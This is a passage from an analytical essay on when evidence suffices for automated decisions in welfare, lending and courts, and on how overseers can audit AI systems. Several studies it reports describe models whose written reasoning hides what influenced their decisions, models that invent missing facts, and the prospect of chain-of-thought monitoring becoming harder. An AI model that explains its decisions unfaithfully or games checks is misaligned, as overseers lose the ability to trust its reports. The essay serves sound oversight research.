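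Resetting the cut-off using scores from after the second look restored the guarantee. With a 10% limit, looking again at borderline cases raised guaranteed coverage from 23% to 32%. With a 5% limit, it lowered guaranteed coverage from 14% to 6%, because the method had more combinations of settings to check and so needed stronger evidence for each. An agency that requests another document in borderline cases would likewise have to calibrate its system on scores from after the documents arrive.

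### The scoring rule and the legal threshold

A conformal method can enforce an error limit, but somebody must choose the limit. One way to choose it is with a scoring rule for language models. Most tests of these models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, found that nine of ten popular tests graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

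They propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. If *p* is the probability that the model's answer is correct, the rule works like this:

1. The expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).
2. Answering is better than abstaining if this is above zero, which means that *p* / (1 − *p*) > *t* / (1 − *t*).
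3. That is true exactly when *p* > *t*.

The second step is the cost-ratio rule for legal verdicts, *p* / (1 − *p*) > *A* / *F*, with the penalty in place of *A* / *F*. A wrong answer corresponds to convicting an innocent person, and abstaining when the answer would have been right corresponds to acquitting a guilty one, because the model loses the point it would have earned.

Kalai and colleagues suggest thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, for which the formula gives penalties of 1, 3 and 9. These match the lowest cost ratios implied by the three legal standards of proof. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but the later version in *Nature* gives 3.

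Abstaining is not comparable to an acquittal if it does harm. An acquittal ends a case, whereas an undecided benefit claim may leave a family without money. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and abstaining scores 0, the system should answer whenever its probability of being correct is above 0.9. If abstaining loses 1 point, the threshold falls to 0.8. The agency could avoid lowering the threshold by continuing to pay the family until it decides the claim.

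In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 4,326 short factual questions. They included the scoring rule in each question, using the equivalent form in which abstaining earns partial credit. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than they would have by never answering. Some of these models now have successors, which may do better.

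The researchers also tried a simple remedy, having each model answer twice and abstain if its answers conflicted. Under ordinary grading, this lowered the models' scores because it removed some lucky guesses. When the questions stated a penalty, it raised every model's score. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore have a reason to reject a method that prevents mistakes.

### Two definitions of sufficient evidence

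Applying the scoring rule requires the probability that an answer is correct, but the answer does not have to come from the documents. Researchers disagree about whether "sufficient" should describe the documents alone or the documents together with the model that reads them.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient for a question if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

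Software can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied it to 115 difficult examples, it agreed with human labels on 93% of them. But a sufficient text can be false. For example, a forged tenancy agreement that names Mrs Hale's partner as a resident would be sufficient to answer the question of whether he lives there.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, object that labelling a text as sufficient or insufficient evidence ignores which model is answering. They measure sufficiency as the probability that a given model answers correctly from the text, which they estimate by sampling ten answers. The same text can therefore be sufficient for one model but not another.

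Their method, SuffiCE, trains a model to predict this probability before it answers. One of their examples is a newborn with Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder. An X-ray shows a blockage, but only a biopsy can confirm the cause. The table shows how often the model Qwen3.5-9B gave the right diagnosis and how confident it was beforehand.

| Evidence | Correct answers | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
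|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 of 10 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and X-ray | 4 of 10 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The untrained model was almost certain regardless of what it had read. On questions that required three linked paragraphs, its confidence rose to 0.71 after it read the first two, but at that point it answered only 6% of them correctly. SuffiCE's confidence was 0.16 on the same evidence. The untrained model seems to have treated more text as better evidence, even when the deciding fact was missing.

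Even with better confidence scores, a model can still be wrong often on a hard task. On hospital cases involving four abdominal diseases, SuffiCE was right 96% of the time when it answered only the half it was most confident about. On the linked-paragraph questions, it was right only 69% of the time, even when it answered just the tenth it was most confident about.

Li and colleagues have a good argument when the question is whether to let a particular model answer. A weak model may misread a complete file, so labeling the file sufficient can give false reassurance. Labeling a file insufficient can also block correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time when the text was insufficient.

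### Correct answers from memory

Some of those correct answers come from what a model learned in training. Suppose the agency asks a model whether Mrs Hale's partner lives with her. The only relevant item in her file is the parcel with his name on it, but the model's training data included a local newspaper story about the couple's flat. The model correctly answers "yes" ten times out of ten.

Joren and colleagues would call the file insufficient because the question cannot be answered from the parcel. Under Li and colleagues' definition, the file is fully sufficient for this model but may be insufficient for another model that was not trained on the story.

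A court would not accept the answer, because it decides on the evidence the parties put before it, with narrow exceptions for facts that nobody could reasonably dispute. The story might be wrong or several years old, but Mrs Hale cannot challenge it because nobody has shown it to her. The model's success rate is system evidence and cannot replace the case evidence missing from the file.

An agency could require both a sufficient file and a high chance that the model interprets it correctly. Joren and colleagues tried a similar combination, using a label for whether the text was sufficient together with the model's confidence to decide when it should answer. Among the answers given, this raised the share that were correct by 2–10%.

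Another way to detect answers from memory is to change the names. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace the people, organizations and places in a question and its documents with invented ones, then ask the model again. If the answer comes from the documents, it should change with the names. Their method makes three versions of each question this way and abstains if too few answers match the original. If the agency replaced the names in Mrs Hale's file and the model stopped answering "yes", its original answer probably came from memory.

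On questions whose documents did not support an answer, GPT-5.1 abstained 5% of the time by itself and 70% of the time with the name-changing method. A method that labelled the text as sufficient or insufficient did about as well, at 71%. But on another set of questions, most of which GPT-5.1 could answer correctly, the labelling method abstained half the time, while the name-changing method almost never did.

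A test that changes names can also reject good reasoning. If Paris and Marseille are replaced with invented cities, nobody can work out that Ali lives in France. Courts let people use ordinary background knowledge to interpret evidence, and this test cannot always distinguish using such knowledge from remembering the answer.

### Choosing a legal authority when none is correct

Many models choose an answer even when the evidence does not support any of those on offer. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues' *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that lacked a known answer, left out necessary information or rested on a false assumption, among other problems. Larger models were not much better at abstaining, and extra training in reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average.

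In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested newer models on CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites a case, and the model must choose which of five holdings, or legal conclusions, the court cited it for. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five was correct. In 1,670 of the excerpts, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct.

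The study covered six generative models, which write their answers, and four "decision models", which give a probability for each option. The table shows six of these ten models.

| Model | Correct on the original test | Chose a holding when none was correct | Abstained when one was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 38% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78% | 67% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75% | 81% | 3% |
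| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 86% | 2% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 88% | 57% | 2% |
| Jev (decision model) | 78% | 30% | 26% |

Accuracy on the ordinary test poorly predicted whether a model would abstain. GPT-6 Luna and Jev were equally accurate on it, but GPT-6 Luna was more than twice as likely to choose a holding when none was correct. Unlike the basic prompt in the Colorado experiment, this test explicitly offered a way to abstain.

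Jev was the most cautious model, but Demir's figures imply that it gave a wrong holding almost as often as Gemini, in about 18% of all excerpts compared with about 19%. When a correct holding was available, Jev was more likely than Gemini to choose a wrong one. It also abstained unnecessarily about six times as often.

These results do not describe the strongest current models, because Demir used mostly cheaper models and ran the generative ones with little or no reasoning. The task was also difficult because the replacement holdings resembled the missing ones. But a lawyer can face the same difficulty, since a search tool usually returns cases that look relevant.

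### Two kinds of failure in fact-checking

Fact-checking systems also have trouble identifying insufficient or conflicting evidence. AVeriTeC is a collection of real-world claims that people labelled as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or having conflicting evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports that no system in a competition using this collection scored above 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for either of the last two labels.

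They found the opposite failure in their own study, where they tested a small language model on 293 claims from AVeriTeC and two collections that use Wikipedia. In 34 cases, the system answered "not enough information" about a claim that the evidence either supported or refuted. In 33 of those cases, it had already retrieved all the necessary evidence, so more searching would not have helped.

In 15 of the 33 cases, the model itself abstained. In the other 18, automatic checks overturned its verdict. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model's reasoning correctly concluded that the evidence refuted this, but its verdict was "supported". The checks found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. On AVeriTeC, the checks lowered accuracy by six percentage points.

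Larger models may abstain too much. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested models of different sizes on 300 claims, giving each model the same evidence. A model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims, while one from the same family with 27 billion was right on 156. The larger models abstained far more often and were no more accurate when they did decide.

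When the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims, the systems still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. That is much better than the 38% to 86% for generative models on CaseHOLD. The tasks differ in several ways, but unrelated passages are probably easier to reject than a holding that resembles the right one.

### What better abstention costs

The easiest improvement is a clearer instruction. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models three-part questions, along with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. When Mohammadi added a sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover something, the rates fell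 to 0% and 6%.

In a pilot with only 30 cases, the instruction made Llama withhold an answer on 7% of the parts that the material did cover, while Claude withheld none. Both models still sometimes overstated the material. For example, "many job sites prohibit bots" became an unqualified "no". A stronger model acting as judge found unsupported additions in 17% to 19% of the covered parts. In a fraud case, a similar overstatement could turn "he sometimes stays there" into "he lives there".

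Training can make a model abstain without an instruction to do so. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) found that the reasoning model Qwen3-4B often detected that information was missing but then invented it. They trained the model on a single problem about the cost of a payphone call, which omitted the initial price per minute. The model learned to imitate a copy of itself that was instructed to abstain from unanswerable questions.

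| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 47% |
| With an instruction to abstain | 90% | 75% |
| After training on one problem | 87% | 86% |

If the two kinds of failure are equally bad, the trained model is better than the original when more than about 8% of questions are unanswerable, but better than just adding the instruction only when more than about 22% are. The method also depends on the example. Training on the same payphone problem with the missing price restored did not help, and neither did training on two of the six other unanswerable problems the researchers tried.

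A second model can provide another check. Demir accepted Gemini's answer on CaseHOLD only when pplx-decider gave the same one. This reduced wrong citations from 18.4% of excerpts to 9.4%. It also raised unnecessary reviews, in which a person checks an excerpt although a correct holding is available, from 3.0% to 12.7%. Since unnecessary reviews rose by 9.7 percentage points and wrong citations fell by 9.0, the second check is worthwhile if a wrong citation is at least about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Most lawyers would probably agree that it is, since a false citation can lead to sanctions and a review only takes time.

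Making errors rare requires much more human review. When Demir counted a wrong citation as ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less by sending more than half of the excerpts to a person.

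## Which standards can be turned into checks on AI decisions

Passing half of the cases to people reduces errors only if those people decide well, so an overseer, such as a regulator, auditor or appeals officer, has to check their decisions as well as the system's. Six of the standards discussed so far are concrete enough to use as routine checks, and the table compares them on five practical questions.

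| Check | Works before the true outcome is known? | Can expose a single bad decision? | Data needed | How to game it | Can the affected person use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold with a calibration audit | The threshold does, the audit does not | No | True outcomes for a random sample | Give everyone an average score, or choose which outcomes count | Only to argue that scores are weak evidence |
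| Checklist of required facts | Yes | Yes, if a listed fact is missing | The file and the list | Keep the list short, or accept poor documents | Yes, if the agency publishes the list |
| Default when evidence is missing | Yes | Yes, if the agency ignored the default | The file and what the agency did next | Record unknown facts as disproved | Yes |
| Reasons tested against the model | Yes | Yes, if the stated reason is false | A way to rerun the model | Choose an easy test, or train the model to pass it | Rarely without expert help |
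| Reporting checklist | Yes, once a study exists | No | A published study | Report a weakness without fixing it | Rarely |
| Adequate event log | Yes | Yes, on what happened in the case | Labelled and linked records | Label events falsely, or leave some out | Only with access to the log |

An overseer who wants to know both how reliable an AI system is and whether a particular decision was supported will need at least two kinds of check. Counting errors across many decisions measures reliability, but it does not identify most of the people the system has wronged. The overseer can find an unsupported decision by reading its file, though one file does not show how often the system makes such decisions.

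### What an audit costs

An agency that acts whenever a score passes a threshold needs a calibration audit, which compares the scores with what turned out to be true. A small sample is enough to reveal large errors. Mrs Hale's claim scored 0.91, but only about 27% of claims with that score were fraudulent. If the agency investigated 20 of them at random, it would find about five frauds instead of the roughly 18 implied by the score. Smaller errors require larger samples, and the agency would need about 300 investigations to distinguish a true rate of 91% from one of 86%.

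An auditor can also count wrong decisions directly. Suppose the auditor draws *n* decisions at random, establishes the right answer for each, and finds no errors.

1. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*.
2. The auditor looks for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Higher rates would make a clean sample even less likely.
3. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).
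4. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*.

If an auditor checks a random sample of *n* decisions and finds no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. About 60 decisions without an error support a limit of 5%, and about 300 support a limit of 1%. If the auditor does find an error, the true rate may still be below the limit, but showing this requires a larger sample.

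| Errors found | Decisions needed for a 5% limit | Decisions needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

With the smallest sample, good systems often fail. A system with a true error rate of 2% is well within a 5% limit, but has only a 30% chance of making 59 decisions without a mistake. If the auditor instead plans to check 124 decisions and allow two errors, the system's chance of passing rises to about 55%.

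Each group that the auditor wants to check needs its own sample, so checking ten groups against a 5% limit takes about 600 decisions. If all ten had error rates of just over 5%, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass by luck. Checking 104 decisions in each group reduces that chance to about 5%.

Staff time is probably the main expense. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), research assistants checked debt cases from a Los Angeles court, with three reading each case and each taking 14.1 minutes on average. At that rate, 60 decisions would take about 42 hours and 300 would take about 210. An agency that stops thousands of payments can spare those hours, though a small one might struggle to repeat the check for every group and every software update.

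A system with a 4% error rate passes an audit with a 5% limit, but it makes 400 wrong decisions in every 10,000. The auditor identifies only the few in the sample, so many of the people affected are left without a remedy. The agency can also pass a calibration audit by giving every claimant the average fraud rate as a score, so the auditor should measure how well scores separate fraudulent claims from honest ones.

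### When nobody observes the outcome

An auditor cannot count errors if nobody learns the right answer. Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of those 700 default. The lender knows that 5% of its approvals went wrong. But the number of wrongly refused applicants could be anything from 0 to 300, and a bigger sample of the lender's records would not narrow that range. So neither the 3/*n* rule nor a conformal guarantee applies.

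Ms Keller's lender can narrow the uncertainty about how many refused applicants would default by lending to a random sample of them, as suggested earlier. It is right to refuse them if more than about 9% would default. Suppose the true figure is 16%. Among 60 random approvals, about ten borrowers would default, which is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 8% to 28%, so the lender still could not be confident that its refusals save money. With 300 approvals and 48 defaults, the range would be about 12% to 21%, all above the 9% threshold, and the lender could be confident. At an average loss of $304 per loan, the 300 loans would cost it about $91,000, and 48 people would have taken on debts they could not repay.

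Random approval is harder to defend when the risk is violence, and no court should release defendants at random to test a "high risk" label. Researchers can compare lenient and strict judges instead, but they learn only about defendants on whom judges disagree.

Fraud agencies have a similar gap if they investigate only flagged claims. In the earlier example, 20 of the 9,330 unflagged claims were fraudulent, and the agency would never find them. Random checks would reveal such cases, but slowly. A sample of 300 unflagged claims would have about an even chance of containing no fraud.

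An overseer can still check whether the decision-maker had the required evidence, even without knowing whether a refused applicant would have repaid or whether Mrs Hale really had a partner at home.

### Required facts and defaults

The Los Angeles cases show how much a check of the file can find. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, which the court grants without a trial. Defendants in the Los Angeles court respond to only 6% of debt collection lawsuits. But California, unlike Michigan's unemployment agency, does not treat silence as proof when a company sues to collect old debts it has bought. The company must still supply certain documents, including a sworn declaration and evidence of who has owned the debt.

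Worledge and colleagues checked 188 cases in which the court had granted such a judgment. Of these, 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, such as a debt that was too old or a missing essential document, 10% had defects that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first. The 4% figure is rough, since a sample of this size is consistent with anything from about 2% to 8%. It measures how often judgments lacked legally required support, which is what a sufficiency check should measure, and not how often defendants owed nothing.

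A check that the affected person can use has little effect if that person never objects. Because the response rate is low, somebody else must run the check too. The court's attorneys review these requests, but they spend only about four minutes on each and have more than a dozen requirements to verify.

Even a factual checklist requires some interpretation. The research assistants' initial agreement ranged from 88% to 100%, depending on the requirement. An agency can also exploit a checklist like the one in the Colorado experiment by listing only what it already has, or by ticking off a document that is illegible or years out of date. The people who benefit from quick decisions should therefore not write the list alone.

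A checklist shows which required facts are missing, and a default determines the decision when they are. An overseer can test whether the default was followed by searching for adverse decisions made while a required fact was still unknown. Each such decision breaks the rule, even if the missing fact is later confirmed. This search would have found Michigan's unsupported findings of intent within days.

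An agency could most easily defeat this check by recording "no reply" as "claim disproved". It could also leave difficult cases open for months while the claimant receives nothing, which has the same effect as a refusal but never appears in a list of refusals. The overseer should therefore record how long cases stay undecided and who goes without money in the meantime. A claimant can use the check simply by asking which document shows the fact the agency relied on.

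### Whether reviewers notice what is missing

Lists of missing facts would help most if people tend to overlook gaps, but the evidence that they do is mixed. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. However, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with planted errors in which doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

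Language models are worse at detecting omitted facts than added or altered ones. Fox and colleagues took accurate notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies, then asked models to score each note against the transcript. Eight model setups scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling accurate notes from copies with added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the copy left out a fact, where 0.5 is chance. Rewording the instructions and taking votes among several answers did not make the models usable for finding omissions.

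The model did better when it first listed the facts established in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. One version of this method flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and had a false alarm rate of 2.7%. Another flagged 37%, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. A flag is therefore fairly strong evidence of an omission, with likelihood ratios of about 9 and 6. But the absence of a flag is very weak evidence that a note is complete, because both versions missed most of the notes with omissions.

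People seem to point out missing content more readily than AI reviewers do. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares comments on instruction files for AI agents. Missing content was the subject of 24.6% of human reviewers' comments and 5.4% of AI reviewers' comments. These shares of comments do not show how many gaps either group overlooked.

The most relevant experiment with people is again from Worledge and colleagues. They asked 66 law students to review debt cases against a list of legal requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the students also saw an AI assistant's verdict on each requirement, with quotations from the file. These students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster.

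Their greater accuracy came mostly from raising fewer false objections. On the five requirements for which the cases had any defects, the published rates imply the following totals:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Valid items wrongly rejected | about 130 | about 70 |

Six of the eight extra defects concerned one requirement: the amount requested must match the original complaint. The assistant helped the students considerably, but there is little evidence that it helped them catch defects in general. Both groups also had the checklist, so the experiment doesn't isolate the checklist's effect. None of these studies compares people who know which facts are missing with people who have only the file. For now, the case for giving human reviewers a list of missing facts rests mainly on common sense and on results from language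 models.

### Testing a stated reason by changing the inputs

If a lender says it refused Ms Keller because of her credit use, an overseer who can rerun the model can change that input and see whether the decision changes. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) calls a decision-maker "self-faithful" if reversing the conditions it names as pivotal also reverses its decision. For example, if a system rejects a patient from a clinical trial and gives as its only reason that the patient's cancer is not stage IV, it should accept the patient if the cancer progresses to stage IV.

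A true reason can fail this test when several reasons apply at once, as in Ms Keller's second loan application. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a language model that told a family its assets were too high for US public housing. This was true, but the family also owned a suitable home, which was enough for a refusal by itself.

An overseer should ask whether the stated reason is true and whether acting on it would change the result. Arunkumar tested 20 models on rules for benefits and computer access. When a case had more than one reason for refusal, the leading commercial models named enough facts to make approval possible 92% to 99% of the time, while small open models did so 23% to 70% of the time. All groups did worse as the number of independent reasons grew.

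Arunkumar also asked other models to judge the explanations. GPT-6 Luna's ratings predicted whether an explanation would help with an AUC of only 0.62 when it was asked whether the reasons were correct, but 0.97 when it was asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Telling the explaining model to name every rule that caused the refusal raised the success rate of all 14 open models that had started below 90%. The official US view is that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. That may be true of a scorecard, where reasons add up, but it is poor advice when each reason is enough on its own for a refusal.

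In those tests, the models explained decisions made by fixed rules, but a model that explains its own decision may leave out what influenced it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues looked for such influences by giving models pairs of loan, job and university applications that differed in one respect. A model may answer the same question differently on different runs, so the decisions in some pairs will differ by chance. These chance differences should go in each direction about equally often, so the researchers reported an influence only if the imbalance was statistically significant.

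In 2,500 invented loan applications, a sentence about religious affiliation made Claude Sonnet 4 approve members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and an acceptable risk in the other. A reviewer who read only one of the two explanations would probably have found it reasonable.

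In other experiments, researchers insert a hint into a question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models this way. When the hint changed their answers, the models acknowledged it between 40% and 90% of the time. Earlier tests had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These percentages depend partly on how researchers count an acknowledgement, since three methods applied to the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers, so someone who receives only the final answer would miss most of them.

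Models can also explain a decision by citing factors that barely affected it. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) let four models choose whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system. The models mostly explained their choices by weighing probabilities against costs. But raising the stated probability of a problem from 10% to 70% changed how often they inspected the evidence by at most 21 percentage points. In selected cases where a model had skipped the inspection, removing the inspection's cost changed the decision at least 91% of the time.

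Written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect OpenAI's models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Testing a model by changing its inputs does not depend on that reasoning, so it should remain useful even if models write down less of what influences them.

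The overseer still has to choose the test in advance, because different tests can favour different reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three common tests. Two of them favour different reasons for the earlier applicant with a missed payment, a debt in collection and a short credit history. If a good reason should reproduce the prediction by itself, "missed payment" is better, because it adds more risk than the short history. If removing a good reason should change the prediction, "short history" is better, because the debt in collection compensates when the missed payment is removed. A lender that can choose the test after seeing the results can defend either reason. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation should guide the choice of test, but they find that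 the legal setting justifies only some of the choices in a US bank's procedure for denial notices.

Developers can also train models to do well on such tests. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes training that makes a model's reasoning a better guide to how it would answer a changed question. This is a real improvement if it carries over to new kinds of changes. To find out, the overseer needs to test the model on kinds of changes kept secret from the developer.

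To test a single decision, the overseer should run the model many times on each version of the input. If the model refuses an applicant in 18 of 20 runs with a sentence about religion and in 3 of 20 without it, chance is not a plausible explanation. That result would be very useful to the applicant, who usually cannot get it without access to the model, and courts often refuse that access.

### What a reporting checklist adds

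A reporting checklist comes too early to catch any particular bad decision, but it can show whether a supplier's study contains the numbers needed for the other checks. It does not set how much testing a system needs. *The Evidence Ladder* (2025) proposes five levels of evidence, from a developer's own tests up to certification with continuing review, and matches them to the stakes. A shopping recommendation needs only the lowest levels. A system that decides who is eligible for welfare should pass a monitored field trial and then obtain certification. The levels are a sensible way to decide what kind of study to demand, but they do not specify a sample size. A field trial with 25 cases and no errors would still be consistent with an error rate of 11%.

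### When a log is adequate evidence

AI agents choose their own sequence of actions, so an overseer may need to reconstruct what one did. Many systems keep logs that reveal any later tampering. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (July 2026), Janssen argued that even an intact log can be useless for a particular finding. Janssen's "evidentiary-adequacy criterion" is that a log is adequate for a finding only if some procedure can determine from the log whether the finding is true.

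For a yes-or-no question about how particular events relate, the log must contain two things:

1. **Legal category.** The log must identify events in the terms that the law uses. An entry that an agent sent a file does not show whether the file contained protected personal data.
2. **Relation.** The log must record the connection on which the answer depends, such as where information came from, or whether an agent's permission was still valid when the agent used it.

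Janssen gives the example of two agents in one company. Agent A may read confidential documents about a planned deal, and Agent B may send messages to the company's share traders, but information from the documents must not reach the traders. An ordinary log shows that A opened a document at 10:00 and B sent a message at 10:05. It would look the same whether or not the message contained information from the document. To show whether information leaked, the log must also record that the document is confidential, that the traders may not receive it, and which information went into the message.

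The same test applies when checking whether a caseworker considered Mrs Hale's tenancy agreement before stopping her payment. The log must identify the document as her tenancy agreement and show that the person who made the decision opened it beforehand. A record that somebody opened "document 14" is not enough. Even a log that meets both requirements would not prove that the caseworker read the agreement carefully.

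Janssen excludes statistical and evaluative questions, such as whether a system is fair, robust or transparent. The answers depend on how the system behaves across many cases rather than on a single case. Two agencies could have identical logs of Mrs Hale's case even if one agency's flags were right 27% of the time and the other's 90%. Thousands of logs could supply data for an audit, but the auditor would still need the true outcomes and a standard for judging the results.

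The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because somebody can label events falsely or leave them out, and a log cannot trace information that an employee reads on one screen and types into another. Janssen also applies the criterion to the EU's AI Act, which has separate articles on automatic logging and human oversight. A basic log might satisfy the logging article without providing evidence that a person could have stopped the system in time.

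The criterion may be too strict for courts, which do not require certainty. If B messaged the traders within seconds of A opening a deal document on 40 occasions, and at no other time, a judge could reasonably find a leak more likely than not from the timing alone. Janssen would say that such a log is grounds only for suspicion. The criterion is more useful before anything goes wrong, when an agency can list the questions it expects to face and check whether it could answer them from its log. Janssen has designed an experiment in which experts would try to answer such questions from three kinds of log, but the report gives no results.

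### Whether checks displace judgment

All six checks measure a substitute for what people want, which is a justified decision. Once staff know what an auditor counts, they have an incentive to improve the count rather than the decisions. *The Evidence Ladder* calls this a Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control.

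Judgment matters most in cases that a checklist does not cover. Suppose Mrs Hale rents informally and has no tenancy agreement, but her landlord and two neighbours confirm that she lives alone. A thoughtful caseworker would accept this, but one who must tick "tenancy agreement received" might leave her claim undecided for months. Another claimant's file might contain a strange detail that nobody pursues because every document on the list is there.

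This is a strong argument against letting a checklist make the decision, but a weaker one against using it to stop bad decisions. In practice, the alternative to a checklist is rarely careful judgment. Worledge and colleagues looked at 92 requests for default judgment and found serious defects in six, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements they reviewed. Michigan later reversed 44% of the fraud findings in cases that had gone to staff. When attorneys have four minutes per file, or staff must apply a bad rule, they can exercise little judgment that a checklist would replace.

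An agency can also limit the damage by treating the checks as a minimum. A failed check would block an adverse decision, but passing would not by itself justify one, and a caseworker could accept other evidence if they recorded why. *The Evidence Ladder* recommends surprise audits, independent evaluators and test cases that change over time. The agency could have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases from scratch, without seeing the results of the checks. If they often disagree with decisions that passed, the checks are measuring the wrong things.

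But a busy reviewer may treat the minimum as the whole job. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial drafts that had an error rate of 30%. When told that the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft, and the rate at which it missed errors rose from 0% to 22.5%. A warning to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified barely helped. The experiment did not test people, but a caseworker who sees "all checks passed" receives similar reassurance. The agency would need to set aside time to review files that have passed, and to tell reviewers how often earlier audits found mistakes in such files.
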